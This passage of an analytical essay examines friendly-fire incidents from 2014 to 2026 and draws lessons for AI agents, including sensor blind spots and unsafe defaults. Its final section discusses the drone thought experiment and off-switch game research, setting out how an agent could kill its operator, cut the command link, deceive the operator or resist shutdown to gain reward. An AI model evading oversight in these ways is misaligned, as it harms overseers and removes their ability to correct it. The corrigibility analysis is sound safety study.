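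At 19:54 the bomber's crew saw muzzle flashes on the ridge, about 150 metres from the group's reported position. The controller, an Air Force specialist who directed air strikes from the ground, asked whether the crew could see infrared strobes, the flashing markers that friendly soldiers carried. The crew saw none. The controller replied that only friendly troops had strobes, so anyone else at that spot was an enemy target. At 20:00 he asked again and got the same answer.

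The ground commander approved the strike as self-defence. At about 20:21, two 500-pound bombs hit the ridge, killing an Afghan sergeant and five Americans, including McDonald, who had climbed up to help. One bomb landed on the requested coordinates, and the other landed eight metres away because of an error in entering or relaying the numbers.

### A search that could not succeed

The crew was searching with a Sniper pod, a high-definition targeting camera fitted under the aircraft. The pod could not detect the soldiers' strobes, which shone at wavelengths of 0.81 to 0.91 microns, because it detected infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. One pilot also scanned the ground through night-vision goggles, which could show the strobes from up to 7,000 metres away, but the bomber was more than 8,000 metres away.

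On the ridge, Staff Sergeant Scott Studenmund wore a working strobe on his helmet, and several soldiers below could see it. Stars and Stripes' *Deaths were avoidable in Afghan friendly fire incident* says that McDonald carried a second strobe up, but Central Command found that he had left his strobe on a pack to mark the lower position.

The crew's answer gave no information about whether friendly troops were present. Suppose a sensor detects strobes with probability *d* when friendly troops are present, and never shows one when they are absent. If it shows none, the odds that friendly troops are there fall to (1 − *d*) times their earlier value. With *d* = 0.9, even odds fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. For the Sniper pod, *d* was 0, so the odds did not change.

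Looking again did not help either, because the pod still could not detect the strobes. Even a crew that was 90 per cent sure its sensor could detect strobes perfectly would be left with that same 9 per cent after a hundred looks, and would have to test the sensor to do better.

Central Command found that all four crew members, other Air Force aviators, other controllers and many ground units wrongly believed that Sniper pods could detect these strobes. The relevant manuals did not mention this limit. According to Air Force Times' *B-1B bombs killed U.S. soldiers after location mix-up* (2014), the pod dated from an urgent request in 2006, so users had had years to discover the limit.

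### What would have stopped the 2014 strike

The crew's best way to test whether the pod could show strobes was to look for them on friendly soldiers already on their screen. At 19:51 the crew had seen muzzle flashes at the group's reported position, and the controller had confirmed that they were friendly. Soldiers there, including McDonald, had strobes. If the pod showed no strobes at that position, their absence on the ridge was no evidence of who was there. Scientists call this kind of check a positive control. Before trusting a test that finds nothing, they try it on a sample that should give a result.

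Simply asking the crew whether the sensor could pick up strobes would have failed. Three minutes after the bombs fell, in an exchange about strobes near the impact, one party asked that question and was told "Affirm".

Two other checks would not have corrected the belief about the pod, but they could have raised doubts about the target:

- **The enemy's reported position.** The controller had placed the enemy 500 metres from the group on a bearing of 230 degrees. The flashes were 150 metres away on a bearing of 300 degrees. Those two points are about 470 metres apart. The mismatch was not conclusive, since some soldiers thought they were under fire from more than one place.
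- **The group's own position.** The formal strike request put the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target. The earlier reports had put them about 150 metres southeast of it. If both were right, soldiers under fire had moved more than 400 metres in about ten minutes, to the far side of the supposed enemy.

The controller later described the 300-metre figure as a mistake. At 20:07 the crew asked only whether friendly troops were still 300 metres west, and the controller said they were. The pod's screen still showed the old position. An accurate distance would also have triggered the "danger close" procedure, which applies to targets within 300 metres of friendly troops and requires the ground commander's initials.

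Unlike the Patriot crews, these people had time for such checks, because about 20 minutes passed between the strike request and the impact. The bomber made three failed passes while the crew struggled with weapon settings and poor radio contact. Central Command thought it unclear whether the soldiers were still under effective fire when the bombs fell, but everyone had kept hurrying because of the phrase.

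### The dispute over blame

The investigating officer, Air Force Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, blamed several people. He accepted that the ground commander had reasonably believed his troops were under attack, but found the identification of the target unreasonable. The controller had relied on the pod's intermittent video without plotting the positions independently. The commander had not made sure he had accurate information on where his own troops were. The crew had failed to challenge the changed friendly position.

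The team was also poorly prepared. It had never been on a mission with the controller, had missed its joint air-support training because an event was cancelled, and had not held a full rehearsal. One key position fell between two pages of its pocket maps.

Others assigned blame more specifically. Defence experts told The Washington Times (2014) that commanders should not have used a B-1B, because its wide orbit took it beyond the range of night-vision goggles. On 28 December the newspaper stressed that the crew was searching for strobes with a pod that could not detect them (The Washington Times, 2014). Nine days later it reported the argument that the controller had given the crew wrong information, and added that nobody had briefed the crew to expect to drop bombs (The Washington Times, 2015). The dispute resumed after CBS's *60 Minutes* questioned the pod. *B-1 Bomber Crews Defend Sniper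 Pod After Friendly Fire Incident* (2018) contrasts that criticism with the investigation's finding that the controller and ground commander had confused friendly and enemy positions.

The crew and the controller each made an error that probably mattered. If the crew had known the pod's limits, they would have answered "we cannot tell", and the controller could not have applied the rule about strobes. The strobes would not have been needed if the controller had known that soldiers had climbed the ridge. But the false belief about the pod was so common that it is hard to blame mainly on this crew. Most of the responsibility for it lies with the organisation that issued the pod without explaining its limits to the people who would depend on it.

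On 19 June, before the argument had ended, the investigators alerted the Air Force's regional command to the mismatch between the strobes and the pod. Two days later the Air Force sent all aircrew a notice on identifying friendly forces. The notice went out 12 days after the strike and more than two weeks before the investigators finished their report. Longer-term changes are harder to establish because the recommendations are blacked out in the published report. In September the U.S. Army's *Afghanistan Fratricide Investigation report findings released* (2014) said only that the Army was reviewing whether its tactics and procedures needed adjusting.

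### Defaults and blind sensors in autonomous systems

An autonomous system's target field should never default to valid coordinates where its own side could be. The receiver's restart value was dangerous because it looked like any other coordinate and would pass any format check. An empty target field would have stopped the request until someone filled it. Zeros would be unsafe, because latitude 0, longitude 0 is a real point in the Atlantic where a friendly ship could be.

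Software can have the same fault. Suppose an AI agent is told to wipe a retired server, but crashes and restarts halfway through. If the target field then defaults to "this machine", the agent will erase the computer it is running on, even though every command it issues is correctly formed. The restart should instead clear the target and require a new one.

A rule can also bar a system from attacking any position its own side is known to occupy. Such a rule would probably have prevented the 2001 strike, but it would not have prevented the 2014 strike, because the friendly positions that the crew and controller were using did not include that of the soldiers on the ridge.

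The system must search for friendly forces whose positions it does not have, but finding none is not evidence that they are absent if the sensor cannot detect them. The system therefore needs a record of which friendly markers each sensor can detect, and from how far away. When the marker or the distance is outside those limits, the search should return "cannot tell" rather than "none found", and the result should not count towards permission to fire. An AI agent that checks whether a database is in use before deleting it has the same problem if the log it checks records human logins but not automated ones. Testing the check first on a database known to be in automated use would reveal the gap.

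## Aircraft shot down by their own side during drone and missile attacks, 2024 to 2026

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other. All four aircrew survived. The cruiser's crew had trusted identification equipment that usually worked but had been failing on and off for weeks, whereas the camera that the bomber crew trusted in 2014 could never have shown a friendly strobe.

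The Gettysburg was leading the air defence of the carrier Harry S. Truman against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the area for about a year. Earlier in the campaign, in February 2024, a German warship had mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, and its missiles failed to reach the drone only because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. Faulty equipment on the Gettysburg contributed to the destruction of a friendly aircraft.

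### Two missiles in about a minute

On the evening of 21 December the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew had expected, and the ships spent several hours defending themselves. The jets then received orders to return to the carrier.

The first jet was a two-seat F/A-18F carrying fuel for other aircraft. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, the crew saw an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile rise from the cruiser, and the pilot assumed it was chasing a drone. The missile then turned towards the jet, and both men ejected before it hit.

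A second F/A-18F, which the first had refuelled shortly before, was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming up at them. The pilot lit the afterburners, kept a hand on the ejection handle and decided to wait one more second. The motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as 100 feet. The cruiser had also picked out a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

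Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while the aircrew described outrunning it and watching it explode in the water. Both could be true, because a disabled missile would still have flown on past the jet. The cause matters for judging the Gettysburg's crew, because a deliberate abort would mean that someone aboard recognised the mistake within seconds.

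### Why the jets appeared as unknown

A Navy cruiser normally has several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft. That night, every one of the electronic ones was impaired:

| Source | What it normally provides | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A coded reply that proves an aircraft friendly | Intermittent faults: old replies stayed on the screen, and some replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted mode, did not appear |
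| Link 16, a military data network | Each aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Weeks of poor performance, and a complete outage of about three hours that evening |
| The ship's main radar | A continuous track of each aircraft | Reduced coverage while the ship's helicopter landed |
| An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft | A wider view from above | Radar problems |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability, a second network | Radar data combined from several ships and aircraft | IFF replies did not match up with its tracks |

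The Link 16 outage lasted from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 UTC, according to the timeline in Air Force Times. The ship fired at 23:25 and 23:26, more than two hours after the network came back. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. The restored network may have encouraged that belief, because operators would have had an obvious reason not to rely on the absence of a report if the network had still been down.

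The radar gap mattered because it interrupted the ship's tracking of aircraft. A cruiser's radar is powerful enough to harm the ship's own helicopter, so the crew shuts down a large part of it during a landing. Coverage returned only shortly before the ship fired. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers of this type, wrote about the incident in Station HYPO's essay *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, months before the Navy's report appeared. He said that at least one operator had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the first jet before the landing, but that someone identified the jet as an incoming missile when the radar found it again.

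If that is right, the ship had identified the jet as friendly and then lost that identification. Something similar happened aboard the AWACS in 1994, when the controllers removed the helicopters' symbol from their display. Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so this detail is less certain than the faults in the table. But the Navy's report later confirmed much of the essay, including the IFF software faults, the radar gap and the failure of the admiral's staff to intervene.

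Eyer also attributes the simultaneous failure of several checks to the single program, part of the Aegis combat system, that carried identification reports to the ship's operators. According to Eyer, this program sometimes held up Link 16 position reports, Mode 5 replies and reports from the electronic warfare team. One member of that team recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer writes that the Navy office responsible for the software had known of the electronic warfare fault since 2021 and had delivered the program without telling the ship about its defects.

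Suppose, for illustration, that three independent checks each fail to recognise a friendly aircraft one time in ten. All three will fail together one time in 1,000. If all three also pass through a program that blocks everything one time in 50, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 48, and a fourth check that uses the same program would barely reduce it. Eyer thinks the operator who pressed the button might have prevented the shootdown by calling out to the captain, because a spoken warning would have bypassed the computer.

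### A safety lock that depended on the faulty equipment

The Gettysburg had an automatic safeguard against this error. Station HYPO explains that before any missile launch, the system sends a Mode 5 query to the target and will not fire if it registers a correct reply. But when the transponder, the receiver or the software fails, the system registers no reply and the crew can still fire.

Designers could reverse this, so that a failed IFF system blocks every launch. That would be dangerous on a cruiser under missile attack, because a software fault would disarm the ship. A better compromise would be a system that keeps checking whether it can recognise aircraft already known to be friendly. If it cannot, it would warn the crew that the IFF safeguard is not working and prompt them for a second kind of evidence before each shot.

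An AI agent that is allowed to delete any file not marked as in use has the same kind of lock. When the service that marks the files stops responding, every file looks safe to delete. The stricter design is usually practical here, because a company loses little if the agent waits an hour for the service to recover.

### What the watch did not know

The jets returned as the watch was changing in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. They saw unknown contacts on their screens, although the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly.

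Several crew members told investigators that the ship had frequent IFF problems, and Link 16 had been visibly worse for weeks. But the failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command, and the strike group had done little about the IFF faults. According to Eyer, the ship also failed to report that the Cooperative Engagement network was down. Each watch therefore depended on the previous one to pass on a list of intermittent faults.

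Intermittent faults are harder to catch than the Sniper pod's permanent blind spot in 2014, which a single trial would have exposed. If an IFF system misses 5 per cent of correct replies, a crew that tests it ten times on a known friendly aircraft has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no fault. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 5 per cent, the crew would need 59 clean tests in a row, which nobody runs at a change of watch. A written log of recent failures would be far more informative if the incoming operators read it.

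Observers on the Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and some communications during the return to the carrier went unacknowledged. The cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning the strike. According to the investigators' findings quoted by The Aviationist, members of the watch did not understand when the strike would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing for the night, but it did not reach every unit involved, and the air and missile defence commander never fully approved it.

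The Houthis responded so quickly that the group reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change had surprised him and he had called his superiors to voice concern. The change put more friendly jets in the air around the ships, on a task the cruiser's crew had not expected, while Houthi missiles and drones were arriving.

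### Seven days out of 45

The Gettysburg's crew had little chance to get used to how the air wing's jets returned, because the ship had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the attack.

The two ships had also trained together less than planned. Before the deployment, the Navy cut an exercise at sea for the whole group from ten days to two, because it was short of refuelling ships on the American east coast. A strike group official told the investigators that the group had simply moved down a list, with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

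Eyer also claims, based on the same unnamed sources, that the Gettysburg had performed badly in its pre-deployment training and that the Navy certified the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers to hold one back. In the published findings, the investigators criticised the proficiency of both the ship's operators and the group's, which gives the claim some support but does not show that the ship should have failed its certification.

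Unlike the helicopters and fighters of 1994, which had separate chains of command, the Gettysburg and the air wing belonged to one strike group under one admiral. Sharing a commander was evidently not enough to give them the same picture of the airspace.

### From unknown to hostile

The computers had labelled the jets "unknown", and people then decided they were missiles. But in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the machine assigned the wrong label.

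While the group was under attack, according to Station HYPO, the defending ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The rationale for this rule is that letting a missile through can do far more harm than shooting down a friendly aircraft. Suppose that a mistaken shot would kill two aircrew and that a missile reaching the carrier would kill 50 sailors on average. The threshold for firing would then be a 2/52 chance, or about 4 per cent, that the target is hostile, so a crew that saw a one-in-ten chance of a missile would be right to fire.

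But that calculation compares firing now with never firing. If the crew can spend 20 seconds on another check and still shoot in time, the fair comparison is between the small extra danger of shooting later and the chance of discovering that the aircraft is friendly. The low threshold is also justified only if the crew's estimate of the odds is sound. On the Gettysburg that night, an unanswered IFF query was especially weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft might well have replied without anyone seeing the reply.

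Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, and AP's summary agrees. This was a less familiar kind of automation bias, in which the crew assumed the system had checked properly when it reported nothing, rather than accepting a false output from it.

The investigators acknowledged that fatigue may have contributed, and there was confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended. A crew that has just spent hours watching for missiles and believes all its own aircraft are on deck needs very little evidence to conclude that it is seeing another missile.

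### Almost five minutes without an order

At 23:25 the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on objects that others had identified as enemy missiles. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that word of a possible friendly-fire incident then spread through the group, but that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who ran the operations room for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

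TWZ's report on the same investigation mentions calls to cease fire that people ignored or did not hear. The two reports are consistent if the callers lacked the authority to give the order. Eyer's sources described one such person aboard the carrier, who announced on the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly but did not repeat it insistently enough to be heard over the noise.

A prompt order would almost certainly not have saved the first jet, because the first warning came in the same minute that the ship opened fire. It might have spared the second crew their near miss, but only if it had come within about a minute. For the rest of the five minutes, the third aircraft was the one at risk, and the Gettysburg's crew held fire on it without being told to. The delay therefore probably changed little, but it is still alarming because nobody in the operations room could have known that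 the cruiser would not shoot again.

The investigators found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain and researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose (*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*) that senior officers are obliged to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. But the admiral's staff would have had to recognise the error and send an order in the short time between the two launches.

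The Navy's way of commanding a battle made this harder. Under "command by negation", a subordinate such as the cruiser's captain acts without asking, and the admiral may veto any action. This is management by exception, as in Patriot's automatic mode, except that the admiral supervises people instead of a machine. If the supervisors are confused and say nothing, the action goes ahead. The Gettysburg fired twice in about a minute, too quickly for experienced officers with several displays and radio circuits to use their veto. A person with a similar veto over an AI agent would often have less time.

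### The finding against the captain

The investigators held Captain Hodges responsible. They wrote that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had been able to understand and reduce the problems with the equipment and the crew before that night.

The same findings contain much of the captain's defence. Earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. He had a poor grasp of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. The shootdown could have been "prevented by action at multiple levels". The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent it but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

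Some people recognised the jets at the time, including the lawyer and the person on the air-defence circuit. This supports the finding that the group as a whole had enough information, although hindsight can bias a judgement about all the information available. It is weaker evidence against Hodges personally, unless the information reached him.

The stronger case against the captain is that he could have acted in the preceding days. IFF and Link 16 had been failing for weeks, and a captain who knew this could have ordered extra checks before anyone fired at an unknown contact. His superiors could have done the same. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he too had failed, by not assessing the combined risk of the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged more questioning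 and better support.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and group cohesion. It does not mention the identification system (IFF) or the data link (Link 16). The Aviationist even states that no mechanical failures contributed, which is defensible only in the sense that the missiles and launchers worked as built.

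Hodges left the ship in January 2025, more than ten months before the Navy published the findings. Several reports say the Navy "relieved" him, a word that can suggest a dismissal but that naval officers also use for a routine handover. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour, and Eyer writes that he was not fired. The Navy says it has disciplined those involved but has not named them or described the discipline.

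### What the Navy has changed

A Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault was "across the board", not confined to the Gettysburg or to cruisers. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting this and other deficiencies in the Aegis system, slightly less than the roughly $60 million price of the lost jet. It has also started 15 training initiatives, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare. The investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of commands.

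According to the officials quoted by TWZ, over 30 American surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region, and many had some of the same technical problems. None of the others is known to have shot down an American jet, so the software alone was not enough to cause the accident. The Gettysburg's short time with its group, the change of watch and the helicopter landing probably explain why it happened on that ship. This also means that other ships were relying on the same faulty identification during missile attacks, and luck may have protected some of their aircraft.

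Repairing the software is the most convincing remedy because it removes a fault from every ship at once and does not depend on a tired operator's memory. But in December 2025 officials said the work was still under way, and they gave no figures for how often the corrected system fails to show a friendly reply. The Army also wrote new software for Patriot after 2003, and testers kept finding similar errors for years.

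The training initiatives are harder to assess because their number alone does not show what they contain. They address a real weakness, since better-prepared operators could have questioned the unknown label or insisted on a cease-fire, but they do not by themselves give ships more time together. The official summary lists the lack of joint training as a cause but does not commit the Navy to a minimum time a cruiser must spend with its group before combat.

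Accounts of the shootdown appeared on social media early in 2025, and the investigators found that the aircrew was upset because nobody seemed to be correcting the problem or taking responsibility. The Navy was already investigating, but the aircrew could see that the same ships, with the same software, were still protecting the carrier.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait at 23:03 US Eastern time on 1 March 2026 (07:03 on 2 March in Kuwait), during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

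Nothing in the official statement supports the early commentary that blamed artificial intelligence. Press reports later attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, which would mean that a human pilot fired the missiles. Software could still have contributed, for example by giving the pilot a false track, but that would need separate evidence.

A single shooter who destroys three aircraft has probably made one identification mistake and acted on it three times, much as the Gettysburg's crew acted on one mistake twice. The losses are therefore poor evidence that identification was failing often over Kuwait, but they suggest that nothing interrupted the engagement after the first hit.

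The March statement does not say whether the F-15Es' transponders were replying, whether the Kuwaiti forces could read the replies, what the Kuwaitis had been told about American flights, or whether anyone tried to call off the attack. The right remedy depends on these facts, since an incompatible IFF set would require different equipment and an unshared flight plan would require better coordination between the two air forces.

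### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 the US Air Force lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. Two days later Central Command announced a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command said Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in the area. The pilot was rescued in good condition, and a full investigation was continuing.

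It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). A near miss could explain the loss, since the second crew over the Red Sea came within about a second of ejecting from an undamaged jet.

Iran's armed forces said that another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, but the semi-official Mehr news agency gave a conflicting account. In its statement, Central Command did not identify the other aircraft's type, the weapon it used or its intended target. It also did not say whether that aircraft had a crew, so the loss cannot yet serve as evidence about human or machine identification.

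## Why a machine might treat its operator as an obstacle

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that a drone had turned on its operator in a simulation. Robinson and Bridgewater reported the talk in the society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. The drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. It scored points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator and, after the trainers deducted points for that, destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

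No such simulation took place, so the story is not evidence of what any machine has done. After the story spread, Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied to Full Fact that the service had run such a simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from.

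Hamilton said the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Shanahan, who helped create the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, defended such exercises in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI* (2023), saying that working through a "what if" gives people ideas for preventing it.

The imagined drone has correctly identified the operator and the tower before it attacks them, unlike the shooter in every military case whose cause is known. The F-15 pilots of 1994, the Patriot crews of 2003 and the captain of the Gettysburg would all have held fire if they had known who they were targeting. Even a perfect IFF reply would not have protected the tower, and would have helped the drone find it.

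### Ten targets and four vetoes

Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys. It may fire unless the operator objects. The operator vetoes four, which keeps the drone from earning another 40 points.

| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Removes the operator, with no penalty in force | 100 | 0 | 100 |
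| Removes the operator, with a 50-point penalty in force | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cuts the communications link | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The penalty for attacking the operator exceeds the 40 points that the drone loses to vetoes, so an attack would lower its score. But the drone can still recover those points by avoiding the vetoes in another way. If the designers also penalise cutting the link, it can fire before the operator has looked at a site, or send a misleading description that the operator will approve. The designers have to anticipate every such route, because the drone can use any they miss.

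A fixed penalty also fails if the operator objects often enough. With eight vetoes instead of four, obeying earns 20 points, while attacking the operator still earns 50 after the penalty. Frequent objections are a sign that the drone is choosing badly, so the penalty stops deterring an attack when the drone most needs supervision.

Changing what earns points replaces one problem with another. If vetoed sites earn nothing, the drone can still earn 100 by silencing the operator before any veto arrives. If only approved sites count, killing the operator gains the drone nothing, but it can earn 100 by deceiving the operator. Awarding 10 points for each veto obeyed would let the drone earn 100 whether it obeyed the operator or removed them, but it would then do as well by provoking vetoes as by destroying missile sites. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes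 earlier work on a similar idea, which could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Hamilton's account has a gap. He said the human gave the final go or no-go, but if the weapons had physically required a "go", the drone could not have scored any more points after killing its operator. In *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters, and why its designers had deducted points for attacks on friendly forces instead of blocking them altogether. The story makes sense for a drone that is allowed to fire when it receives no instruction, as Patriot is in automatic mode.

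Clark (2026) makes the general argument in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that treats its goal as settled, and gives an override no credit for correcting mistakes, can expect to achieve less of that goal while somebody is able to override it. But if weakening the override would hinder the goal more than help it, the agent has what Clark calls "a regret" instead of an incentive.

A benevolent goal gives only partial protection. An agent that aims at people's welfare has a reason not to kill them, but it may still gain by keeping its overseers from using their veto. Clark points out that the overseers are usually a small share of the people whose welfare counts. Suppose a system protects a force of 5,000 and weighs everyone's welfare equally. Even if deceiving its two overseers destroyed all their welfare, the loss would be 0.04 per cent of the total, and a 1 per cent gain elsewhere would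 outweigh it. If welfare simply adds up and the harm stays with the overseers, as Clark assumes, programming a system to protect its own side would not by itself protect the people supervising it.

### The off-switch game

The incentive can reverse if the agent treats a veto as information about whether its plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this with one robot, one human and a single decision. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure whether a particular action would. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or press the off switch.

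Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. An overseer who never errs would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the overseer errs at rate *e* on both good and bad actions, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*.

The table repeats the calculation for a more confident robot.

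| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring stops paying when *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |

In the first row, a robot with a very unreliable overseer switches itself off, which is safe. In the other two rows, it goes ahead without asking. When it is 99 per cent confident, it stops deferring to any overseer who is wrong more than about one time in fifty.

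Deferring helps the robot only if the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. If someone pressed the switch at random, the press would give the robot no information about the action, and the robot would do better to avoid it. At *e* = 0.5, deferring in the second row is worth 3.5, half the value of acting. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch in a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

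They also derive a formula for a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

π′ measures how sharply the human's likelihood of permitting the action rises with its value, E[π′] is its average, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original assumptions about both were typically unrealistic.

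A site is worth 10 points to Hamilton's drone whether or not the operator objects. The operator's veto therefore carries no information about the drone's score, so the drone has no reason to defer to it.

Overconfidence could also lead an agent that has misidentified a target to treat its operator as an obstacle. An agent that was 99 per cent confident in an error like Patriot's classification of the Tornado would calculate that an operator who called off the shot was probably mistaken. If it had learned from records of crews approving bad shots, it would also have grounds for a high estimate of *e*, which would give it a further reason to bypass human supervision.

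Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Their model covers only one decision, with the human as the only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might do best to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

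*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result applies only to an agent already trying to serve the human's interests, which is an unsolved problem. Garber and colleagues extended the game in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and found, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises, that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, a drone might see a missile crew loading a launcher while its operator, looking at an older picture, vetoes the strike. If the drone cannot pass on what it sees, ignoring the veto may serve the operator's own aims, but the operator could not tell this from a malfunction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes goals that would guarantee deference even in a one-round version of this extended game.

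### Learning from interruptions

A system can also come to avoid its operator without planning to, because interruptions affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it in. If those trips earn nothing, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though nobody meant to teach it that.

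Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Both of the standard methods that Orseau and Armstrong compare keep a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to:

- **Sarsa** updates the estimate using the action that actually comes next. If a human has forced that action, the interruption lowers the estimate.
- **Q-learning** updates it using the best action available next, whether or not the robot gets to take it. The trip outside keeps its value of 1.

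Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up behaving as though none will happen again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under standard conditions, and that Sarsa has it after a small change. A drone trained this way would gain nothing by destroying the tower, because it would already value every site as if no veto were coming. But the veto must work by taking over the drone's behaviour, for example by making it turn away. If the operator instead locks the weapon after the drone has tried to fire, the missing points become part of the task, and the drone can learn that it scores better without an operator.

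The proofs require the agent to ignore a share of interruptions so that it can explore enough, though that share shrinks as training proceeds. In the proof for an idealised agent that can learn any predictable environment, about 7 per cent of attempted interruptions would still have no effect after a million steps. That rate may be tolerable in a simulator, but it would hardly be tolerable with live weapons.

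Safe interruptibility also means that the agent learns nothing from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already specified the right reward. If they have not, the drone will attack the same wrong sites whenever nobody intervenes. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot treats being stopped as evidence that its plan was bad. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their approach works for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers train many of today's language models with such methods.

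### Whether a trained system pursues its score

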